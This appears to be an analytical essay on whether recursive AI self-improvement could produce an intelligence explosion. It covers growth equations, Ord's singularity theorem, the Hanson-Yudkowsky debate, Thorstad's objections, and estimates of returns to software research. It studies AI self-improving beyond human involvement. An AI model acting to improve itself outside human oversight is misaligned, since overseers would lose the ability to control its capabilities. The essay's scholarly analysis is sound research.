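The formula leaves out several factors that could raise or lower the result. It assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers use more of whatever has become cheap. If simulations cost almost nothing, engineers can run thousands of them and build fewer prototypes, so progress may speed up more than the formula predicts.

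The formula also measures how fast a fixed amount of work gets done, not how much improvement the work brings. If the next improvement takes ten times as much work as the last one, a 9.9-fold speed-up leaves progress slightly slower than before. The formula also describes only a single round. As machines improve, they may take over a larger share of the work and do it faster, so both *f* and *s* could rise from one round to the next. If *f* stays at 90%, the time per round can never fall below a tenth of what it was, but that limit disappears if *f* keeps rising towards 100% and no slow steps remain.

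Finally, the formula represents a machine as a faster version of the worker it replaces. Ord points out a similar gap in recent economic models of self-improving AI, which track how efficiently AI uses its hardware. He calls this an "efficiency explosion", because the systems do more work of the same quality. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky guesses that having more minds helps least, having faster or larger minds helps more, and having better-designed minds helps most. As he says, no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output. If a machine finds designs that people would never have thought of, no value of *s* captures the benefit. But we can't estimate the size of that benefit from the history of partial loops, because people supplied the insights in those loops.

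### How far the record should change anyone's mind

Bayes's rule shows how much the absence of a past runaway should change someone's confidence in the explosion claim. Suppose, using illustrative rather than measured probabilities, that someone initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is false, there was certain to be no runaway so far. How much their confidence should change then depends on how likely the absence of a runaway would be if the claim were true.

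A narrow version of the claim says only that closed loops run away. Since people have always done much of the work, this version fits the record very well. Give it a 95% chance of producing no runaway so far, with the other 5% for the possibility that somebody would have closed a loop by now. The new probability is

(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%.

A broad version says that any loop in which tools improve tools tends to run away. If seven independent loops each had a one-in-five chance of doing so, the chance that none of them did would be about 21%. Rounding this to 20%, the new probability is

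(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

| Starting probability | After the record, if the claim covers only closed loops | After the record, if it covers any improving loop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 49% | 17% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 64% |

Wherever we start the record, it is strong evidence against the broad claim and almost no evidence against the narrow one. Good made the narrow claim, since his argument begins with a machine that surpasses people at everything, including design. People who cite AI systems that write some of their own code as proof that the explosion has begun are relying on something closer to the broad claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that more AI involvement in research is not enough to show sustained self-improvement. It adds that people, AI systems, automatic tests and hardware can form a self-improving loop together, so the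 process does not require one program to rewrite itself.

The narrow claim that defenders retreat to is weaker, because it doesn't imply that anyone will close a loop soon. Sixty years without a closed loop is some evidence that closing one is difficult, and that bears on El Louadi's conclusion, which is about the near future. Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky used for the biased coin, gives a rough idea of how strong this evidence is. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of at least one success in the next ten years, after sixty without any, is about 14%.

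But we could also count trials by the amount of relevant research. If the next ten years bring as much research as the previous sixty, the same rule gives a chance of about 50%. By El Louadi's own figures, yearly spending rose almost fivefold in five years, so counting each year equally makes little sense. Sixty years sounds like a long series of failures mainly because it measures time instead of work. Neither percentage is a serious forecast, because the rule ignores everything we know about the problem.

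### Trends against causal models

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether past trends are the right kind of evidence. We can predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because we know how it affects nerves and muscles. Both methods give the same prediction, but only the second could have worked for the first person to drink it.

Psychologists have found good reasons to prefer the first method in everyday forecasting. People predict the date they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine doing it step by step. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called recalling past cases the outside view and imagining the steps the inside view. Planners who know all the details of a project tend to be too optimistic, because they think of reasons this one will go better than the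 others.

In a post reprinted in the debate, Hanson argues that new concepts are far too easy to come up with, so people should test them on nearby, familiar things before applying them to distant ones. For example, someone who explains the huge voids in distant space by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. For AI, he preferred the concepts of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. He has kept to this view. In *Vet Abstractions*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says his main criticism of discussions about AI risk is that they rely on untested abstractions.

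Yudkowsky agreed that the outside view works best for problems that resemble many earlier ones. He thought it failed when the causes behind a trend were about to change, and borrowed an argument from the economist Robert Lucas to explain why. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship they call the Phillips curve. This suggested that the US Federal Reserve could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. When it did, employers and workers came to expect rising prices and adjusted to them, and the relationship shifted. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas concluded in 1976 that a pattern seen under one policy may not hold under another, so economists should model the causes of people's behaviour.

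Yudkowsky saw Moore's law as a pattern of this kind, because it described how quickly human engineers improved chips. In 2001 he asked the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil why Kurzweil's graph of computing power continued on the same trend even after the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky found it strange that such machines would improve chips only at the human pace. Minds a million times as fast as ours would experience the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in 21 hours, so he saw no reason why their next generation of chips should still take eighteen months.

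Yudkowsky challenged Hanson's rule about testing ideas nearby by asking how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before it arrived. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This is a weakness, since the rule might have failed for one of the most important changes in the history of life. It can still be a good rule, because most new theories are wrong, and a forecaster who believed all of them would make many more mistakes than one who occasionally missed a revolution.

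Yudkowsky's method has less of a track record. In 2008 he could not think of a historical case in which rough reasoning about causes had conflicted with a trend. In 2013 he brought up the Phillips curve, a case where the two conflicted and the reasoning about causes proved right. But economists in that case already had decades of data on inflation and unemployment, and nobody has similar data on machines that design their successors.

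Lucas's argument also shows only that a trend may break, not whether progress would speed up or slow down. Yudkowsky argued that it would speed up. He reasoned that human engineers could not have kept up steady exponential progress if chips had become harder to improve so quickly that even machine researchers would see no acceleration. His reasoning holds if people did nearly all the design work. But if computers did much of it, as in the sceptics' account where each generation takes twice as much computing power to design, the difficulty could have risen steeply without slowing Moore's law. Machine researchers would then have no more success in speeding it up. The record of chip density fits both explanations. Yudkowsky's imagined experiment with computers in sealed boxes could distinguish them, but nobody has run it.

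Yudkowsky also complained that people who take the outside view can't agree on what AI resembles. Kurzweil compared it to Moore's law, and Hanson to farming and industry. An online commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true so far. Yudkowsky listed growth curves for chess programs, chips, brains and scientific papers, and found no single law behind them. He argued that each describes part of a larger picture, so a good theory has to be consistent with all of them.

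Hanson answered that no comparison is simply superficial or deep, because things can be alike for one purpose and different for another. A hammer's weight and length matter for how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter for how it would look on a wall. This is a good defence of comparing AI with farming, but it also makes the sceptics' induction harder to defend, because they have to explain why "improves its own means of improvement" is the feature that matters for predicting a runaway, when the share of the work that people do seems to matter at least as much.

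Like Yudkowsky, Hanson expected growth to accelerate, but he thought a whole economy would take part in the acceleration. Hanson said their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### What would count against the claim

If past cases can't count as evidence against an intelligence explosion because none of them closed the self-improvement loop, they can't count as evidence for one either. Defenders then can't cite the rise of human beings, the first self-copying molecules or the growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky was fairly careful about this, and compared self-improving AI with the origin of life only to indicate how large a change he expected. But he did use human evolution as evidence about the returns on better brains.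 That is legitimate if a causal model explains which features carry over to AI, and sceptics can use chips and EURISKO as evidence on the same condition.

Defenders may also judge whether a loop was closed by whether an explosion followed. Yudkowsky's explanation that EURISKO stalled because it did not understand itself is plausible. But if people explain every future failure this way, "closed" will just mean "explosive", and no observation could refute the claim that closed loops explode.

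A commenter on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011) raised this problem early on, calling a forecast that covers several decades without clear milestones "equivalent to a wild guess" and comparing it with a prediction in a 1966 radio programme that people would control the weather by 2000. Another commenter suggested milestones such as answering questions in ordinary language, fixing bugs automatically and learning new skills. AI systems have since reached several of these, but they are milestones on the way to general AI, and someone who expects AI to improve gradually would predict them too.

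The charge that Yudkowsky never said what would prove him wrong is false, because in 2008 he described outcomes that should not happen if he was right. In one, a crudely built AI improves itself from a low level to that of a very smart human and then gets stuck. In another, programmers push an AI smoothly past the human level, but it never understands its own workings or sets off an explosion. In a third, many specialised AIs, none of them more capable than a person overall, trade knowledge and skills and together make the whole economy grow faster.

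But most of these outcomes can appear only once AI has reached or passed the human level. Yudkowsky did name one earlier sign. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it contributed little to its own improvement, and said this would count against his view to some degree. AI development up to 2025, as El Louadi describes it, looks a lot like the first part of that path.

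One of Yudkowsky's supporting arguments has also held up poorly. He expected AI systems to share very little of what they had learned, because each had a different design and developers would find it easier to train a new system from scratch. Developers now routinely build on models that others have trained, and quite different models can exchange information in plain English. This weakens his case that a single system would become far more capable than all the others, but it doesn't rule out a runaway in which a whole population of AI systems improves together.

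A fair test would define "closed" in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that people who talk about autonomous self-improvement should specify how much human involvement remains and where. The claim also needs a condition that could turn out to be false, such as the one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI must improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find.

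According to another comment on lukeprog's post, a more intelligent machine may be better at designing machines of a given level even if designing one better than itself is no easier. An AI with an IQ of 180 might be much better than people at designing one with an IQ of 190, yet take longer to do so than people took to design the first AI. These IQ figures are no more meaningful than Chiang's, but the point doesn't depend on them. The relevant measure is whether the time between equal steps gets shorter as machines take over more of the work.

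Researchers can look for this before the loop closes. If machines a thousand times as fast as people go from doing half of AI research to doing 90% of it, then by the formula the same work should get done about five times faster. If the steps come no faster, either the remaining tenth has become more difficult or each step now takes much more work. Either result would count against an explosion, and the second would weaken the narrow claim as well as the broad one. The comparison works only if staff and hardware stay the same. AI companies keep adding both, so anyone who applies the test has to estimate how much of the progress came from the additions.

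## The returns that self-improvement needs

If machines did all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware, each gain in efficiency would let them do more research on the same chips. But the next improvement would usually be harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. Progress would speed up only if the supply of research labour grew faster than the difficulty of the work. Economists who study growth have an equation for this.

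### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general, and Ord explains how recent authors have adapted it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI systems, so that doubling *A* lets them do the same work with half the compute, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β).

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for losses from working in parallel. When the number of researchers doubles, they duplicate some of one another's work and spend more time coordinating, so they get only 2^λ times as much done, or about 1.5 times as much if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

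The effect of β is easier to see in the percentage growth rate, which we get by dividing both sides by *A*:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(−β).

With a constant number of researchers, growth slows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. Progress stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing, as it did in the chip industry.

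In a closed loop, the AI systems themselves provide the extra researchers. If *C* is the compute available for running them, then *L* = *CA*, because halving the compute that each AI researcher needs makes room for twice as many. (Solomonoff's 1985 model also let the machine workforce grow with its own results.) Substituting this for *L* gives

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ−β).

Since *C* is fixed, how the growth rate changes depends on the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. The condition for acceleration is usually written as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β.

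This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. After *A* has doubled, keeping up the same pace takes 2^(1/*r*) times as many researchers, while the gain in efficiency allows exactly twice as many. If *r* is 1.2, the work needs only 1.78 times as many, and the surplus speeds up progress. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum post, describes nearly the same condition: growth is faster than exponential if each doubling of software quality takes less than twice as much work as the last. So progress can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, provided they don't get harder too quickly.

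The table compares three cases, taking the length of the first doubling as 1.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Researchers needed after each doubling | 1.78 times as many | Twice as many | 2.30 times as many |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | The same | 7% longer |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
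| Time for twenty doublings | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes a year, all ten take seven and a half years in the accelerating case and almost fourteen in the slowing one. But someone who had observed only the first two or three doublings would have to detect whether each took about 7% more or less time than the last. Ord stresses that the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, and our measurements of AI progress are rough.

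The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, *r* is 2 and each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, *r* is also 2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a steeper example, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, and by the end the growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

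Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, the whole exponent of *A* in the equation for d*A*/d*t*, which is 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, so both definitions always give the same answer on whether progress accelerates. But his *r* is 1.1 in the first column of the table and 0.9 in the last.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that the rise in the growth rate has to last. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware, so a burst of progress that soon settles back to a steady rate does not count. In the paper's model, each 1% added to cumulative research, after subtracting duplicated work, changes the growth rate by (*r* − 1)%, so an *r* of 1.2 raises it by 0.2%.

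The condition does not specify a particular level of intelligence. Good began with a machine that surpasses people at everything, but *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where a small gain in an AI's research ability raises future productivity by more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. Whether an AI is above that threshold also depends on how many ideas its field has left, so a brilliant AI could be below it in a field with few and a mediocre one above it in a field with plenty.

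### Whether more efficiency means more researchers

The step from efficiency to labour is the most questionable part of the derivation. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, rely on it in a 2025 paper defending the singularity hypothesis. A critic commenting on *rebooting the singularity*, the forum post that announced the paper, objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two researchers, because each person brings different ideas and training. The critic also pointed out that language models need exponentially more compute for linear gains in accuracy.

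Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on different questions in parallel, rather than all trying to answer the same question more accurately. He asked the critic to imagine Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory, and a machine that can duplicate her. The copies would start with the same background but could retrain and develop new ideas. A laboratory that hired people instead would have to accept less and less able candidates as it grew. The critic accepted that a few copies of Ava would do proportionately more work, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory".

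They may both be right, at different scales, since a few Avas could easily find separate projects and a million might not. The exponent λ already allows for some duplication, but economists developed it for human researchers, and copies could duplicate more of each other's work. If useful labour grew only as *A*^0.8, then with λ = 0.6 the exponent on *A* from labour would be 0.48 instead of 0.6. With a β of 0.5, that modest loss would be enough to make progress slow down instead of accelerating.

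*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that running a finished model with less compute allows proportionately more AI researchers, while training with less compute leads to more capable ones. The basic equation covers only the first kind of efficiency. Ord therefore regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could always spend part of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

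The estimate is only a lower bound if the labour is useful. AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking, and a larger workforce on fixed hardware has to share the same chips. If every additional researcher just waited to run experiments, λ would fall towards zero and *r* would fall with it.

### Generation time and singularities

If λ and β stay constant, any *r* above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity. In the first column of the table, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first doubling. But Ord found that this result depends on the equation's unrealistic assumption that improvements feed back into research without delay.

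Even without a delay, growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach a singularity. Ord's simplest example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, where *A* is squared in every equal interval, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but *A* is finite at every date. Ord thinks growth of this kind is possible if each researcher's output increases with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for instance because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had proposed the same equation earlier because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

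In continuous equations, only a narrow range of cases grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite in a finite time. Such growth becomes the normal case when improvement comes in separate steps. The howl from a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker also grows in steps, but we don't notice them because sound takes only about a tenth of a second to go round the loop. A generation of AI takes much longer, because people or machines have to design, train and test the new system before it can contribute to research.

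Suppose that every generation takes a month. Only a finite number of generations can then pass before any given date, and each multiplies *A* by a finite number, so *A* never becomes infinite and there is no singularity. This is true however large the multipliers are, and even if the doubling time shrinks towards zero. For example, if the first generation doubles *A*, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight and so on, *A* will be about 3 × 10²³ times its original value after a year.

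Ord's theorem, published in August 2026, gives the exact requirements for this kind of stepwise growth. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th step. *A* reaches a singularity if and only if

- the generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- *A* eventually passes every finite level as the steps continue.

He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time. The generations must shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite, and becoming as short as we like doesn't guarantee that. If they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a thousand take about seven and a half years, a million take about fourteen, and the total grows without limit. But if they last 1 year, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many fit into about 1.64 years.

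If generation times shrink too slowly, no amount of improvement per generation can produce a singularity. When the *n*th generation takes time 1/*n*, there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. When it takes 1/*n*^1.01, which shrinks only slightly faster, there is a singularity even if the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This is because *A* can pass every finite level by a certain date only if it increases infinitely many times before that date and the increases do not add up to a finite total.

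The computer scientist Ed Felten had already written in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that ordinary super-exponential growth does not lead to a literal singularity, and that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect one. Ord's theorem implies that any such reason would have to include a way for the generation time to shrink toward zero.

He considers this highly unlikely. Some feedback loops in AI, such as developing a new technology for printing chips, take decades. Designing a better training process takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, within seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes it good at research. If a model redesigned only its scaffold, it would probably soon run out of improvements.

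If the generation time falls to a fixed minimum and each generation still improves *A* by the same percentage, growth settles into a fast exponential, without a singularity. For example, if each generation doubles efficiency and the generation time falls from a year to a month, efficiency grows about 4,000-fold a year instead of doubling. Ord describes a plausible sequence in which progress starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as machines shorten each generation, continues at a high constant rate, and levels off as the systems approach a ceiling.

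How soon such a minimum matters depends on how sharply progress accelerates. If generations start at a year and each takes half as long as the one before, as in the simple version of Solomonoff's model, it takes about four doublings for them to shrink to a month. If each takes only 7% less time, as in the case with an *r* of 1.2, it takes about 36 doublings, and AI would have to be almost 70 billion times as efficient by then. With such mild acceleration, software would probably run out of possible improvements long before the length of a generation became the obstacle.

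The theorem is therefore a strong argument against an infinite explosion but a very weak one against a large one. Ord warns that AI research running at ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress each year, which could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape. He also warns against reading too much into short-term measurements. A measure of AI could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern forever without reaching a singularity, though many people would take it as a sign that one was approaching. An *r* measured below 1 today could also rise later. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, because growth rates alone do not show whether the loop is getting shorter.

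### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its progress would then accelerate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. He considers such acceleration an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, especially since rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

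Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues had found for chips and crops. He also cites drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He attributes the decline to the problems rather than the people working on them, so he expects machines to face the same difficulty.

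He is probably right about that, but the growth equation already includes the difficulty as β. β would have to exceed λ to rule out acceleration, and falling productivity does not show that it does. For chips, one of Thorstad's main examples, research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. The figures for drugs don't give a relevant *r*, because new drugs do not supply the labour for discovering more drugs.

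Thorstad argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. But in a closed loop the research workforce also compounds, doubling each time efficiency doubles. His argument works if difficulty compounds faster, which is the question at issue. He could answer that β may increase as the easy ideas run out. That possibility is a good reason not to project an early *r* over many orders of magnitude, because the equation doesn't guarantee constant exponents.

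Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, both in the slow steps that Amdahl's law describes and in software, where programmers have worked on some basic algorithms for so long that little improvement may remain. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* pointed out that for any given task and hardware, some program is the most efficient possible, so a program at 25% of that efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. With an *r* of 1.2, the two doublings together would take 1.93 times as long as the first alone, compared with 2 times at a constant pace, so the acceleration would end before anyone noticed it. How far efficiency can rise therefore matters as much as *r*.

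The physical limits he describes concern hardware. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly produces heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are serious obstacles to an explosion driven by better chips. A software intelligence explosion would use existing chips, so the same limits would restrict how far it could go but wouldn't prevent it from starting.

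Thorstad then argues that the positive arguments for an explosion are weak. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very start of the field and, as Thorstad observes, switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer, and it isn't clear that the machines Turing designed could design anything. These criticisms succeed, so the example leaves the proportionality thesis possible but almost unsupported.

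The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his model, the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals the design effort that goes into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort that one unit of improvement takes. If the AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If he assumes instead that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic and leads to a singularity. In his example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

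Bostrom infers falling recalcitrance from history, assuming that computing systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad answers that the effort behind chips rose 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing. But Thorstad confuses the effort per doubling, which did increase, with the effort per added transistor. A doubling late in the period took 18 times as much effort as one at the start but added around two million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 100,000. By Bostrom's definition, recalcitrance fell, though less steeply than he assumed, and his model still gives hyperbolic growth with the corrected figure.

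Thorstad's better objection is that a computer with twice as many transistors is not twice as intelligent. If so, we can learn little from the history of chips about the recalcitrance of intelligence, however we measure effort. He also examines Bostrom's other reasons for expecting easy progress, such as training AI on more text or running it on more hardware. He agrees that these could plausibly improve AI, but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue long enough to produce superintelligence.

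Some defenders have responded by claiming less. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but calls it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to affect safety. This position is reasonable, and Thorstad's arguments weaken it much less, because a period of acceleration that covers ten doublings doesn't require endless ideas or an absence of physical limits. But retreating to it concedes a good deal to Thorstad, who set out to refute the claim about orders of magnitude.

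### Chess and the choice of scale

Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power had brought roughly linear gains in performance.

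Felten had made this argument about chess in a 2018 series of posts for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts their results, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the points in their games. Over more than thirty years, computers became exponentially faster and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, yet the ratings of the best programs rose almost linearly.

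Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's intelligence had to double to add a fixed amount to its design ability. Intelligence *I* would then grow at a rate proportional to log *I*, reaching roughly *T* log *T* after time *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Self-improvement would continue indefinitely without an explosion. Felten could not prove that design is like this, but he considered it very plausible given his work on computational complexity, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

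Several readers objected that Elo ratings make exponential progress look linear. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that another scale, which he called ExpElo, would predict exactly the same results. ExpElo uses the ratio between two players' scores instead of the difference, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in ExpElo. Ord explains that the ratio is more fundamental, since an Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of strength that gives the odds of winning. Computers gained about 50 Elo points a year, so the best program's odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled about every 2.4 years.

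Felten still preferred Elo, because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. These reasons show that Elo is convenient for ranking people, but not that 200 points represent the same amount of intelligence at every level, let alone the same amount of research ability. One reader argued that only the order of the players is real and that any numbers we attach to it are arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably true of chess, but that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the percentage of images a program misidentifies.

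Error rates have the same problem. Reducing errors from 2% to 1% raises accuracy only from 98% to 99%, but it doubles the average number of images between mistakes. Ord uses a similar example to show that a measure can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. As a system's accuracy approaches 100%, the time between its failures grows to infinity, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. He gives the same warning about the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long people would need for them. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but an AI that achieved it could still be poor at learning or at having original ideas.

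Chess also has a ceiling, Felten noted, because nobody can play better than perfectly. He cited research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of around 3600. The best programs at the time were already rated between about 3400 and 3500, so he concluded that progress would soon level off on either scale. But chess has fixed rules, and we don't know where the corresponding limit for AI research lies.

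Small gains on a scale can also have large effects. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The 476-point gap means Komodo should win about 94% of games against Carlsen and about 99.8% of five-game matches. An investor who earns 1% a year more than everyone else can likewise become enormously rich. So even if intelligence grew only linearly by some sensible measure, its consequences could grow much faster.

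Gwern mainly argues against the technologist Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that the AI could do better by copying itself, which costs almost nothing. Naam's calculation also has the AI start from scratch each time, whereas real developers improve the best existing system. These replies don't refute Naam's more general point that each further gain may take steeply more work, which corresponds to a high value of β in the growth equation.

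Felten's *T* log *T* result holds only if a machine that is twice as powerful does hardly any more research than before. Chess programs are roughly like this when they choose a single move, since doubling their thinking time makes them only a little better. But with twice the computing power, a chess program can also play two games at once and so finish twice as many. AI research contains both kinds of work. Testing a hundred variations of a training method is like playing a hundred games, while finding a fundamentally new method may be more like finding one very deep move. Chess ratings don't measure how much of AI research is of each kind.

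The choice of scale matters less for a literal singularity. Ord points out that if a measure grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and both show a singularity on that date. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale, and nearly all realistic forecasts concern acceleration over a limited range. We therefore learn very little from a claim that intelligence is growing exponentially, or only linearly, unless we know the unit.

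Efficiency has a much clearer unit, because researchers can choose a fixed task and measure how the compute it needs changes from year to year. This is why recent models of self-improving AI mostly treat *A* as efficiency, even though Good's argument was about intelligence. But an estimate of *r* for efficiency can predict how much compute AI will need for work it can already do, not when it will be able to do something new.

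## Estimates of whether AI research can accelerate itself

Researchers estimate *r* for AI from records of past progress. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of efficiency and *h* that of research effort. Progress holds steady when the extra effort exactly makes up for the growing difficulty of the work. In the growth equation this means that λ*h* = β*g*, so

*r* = λ/β = *g*/*h*.

If research effort in a field doubles every twelve months and efficiency every ten, *r* is 1.2. The same kind of calculation gave the figure of about 5 for chips. The calculation is much less certain for AI, because nobody has good records of either growth rate, and because the condition *r* > 1 applies only if machines do all the research and don't have to wait for chips.

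### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) used this method in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of software with how quickly research inputs had grown, and estimated *r* at between 1 and 4. They assume that AI systems already do all AI research, and conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended this work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* to cover the size of the initial speed-up and how far software is from its limits. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made estimates for separate areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

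Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, collects these figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own. He also includes a 2024 estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
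| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central figures are above 1, but this is weaker support than it looks because the estimates share a source. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. The ranges are also wide enough to include both acceleration and slowdown. With an *r* of 4, each doubling of efficiency would supply twice as many AI researchers, when only 1.19 times as many would be needed to keep progress at the same pace. With an *r* of 0.83, progress would slow down.

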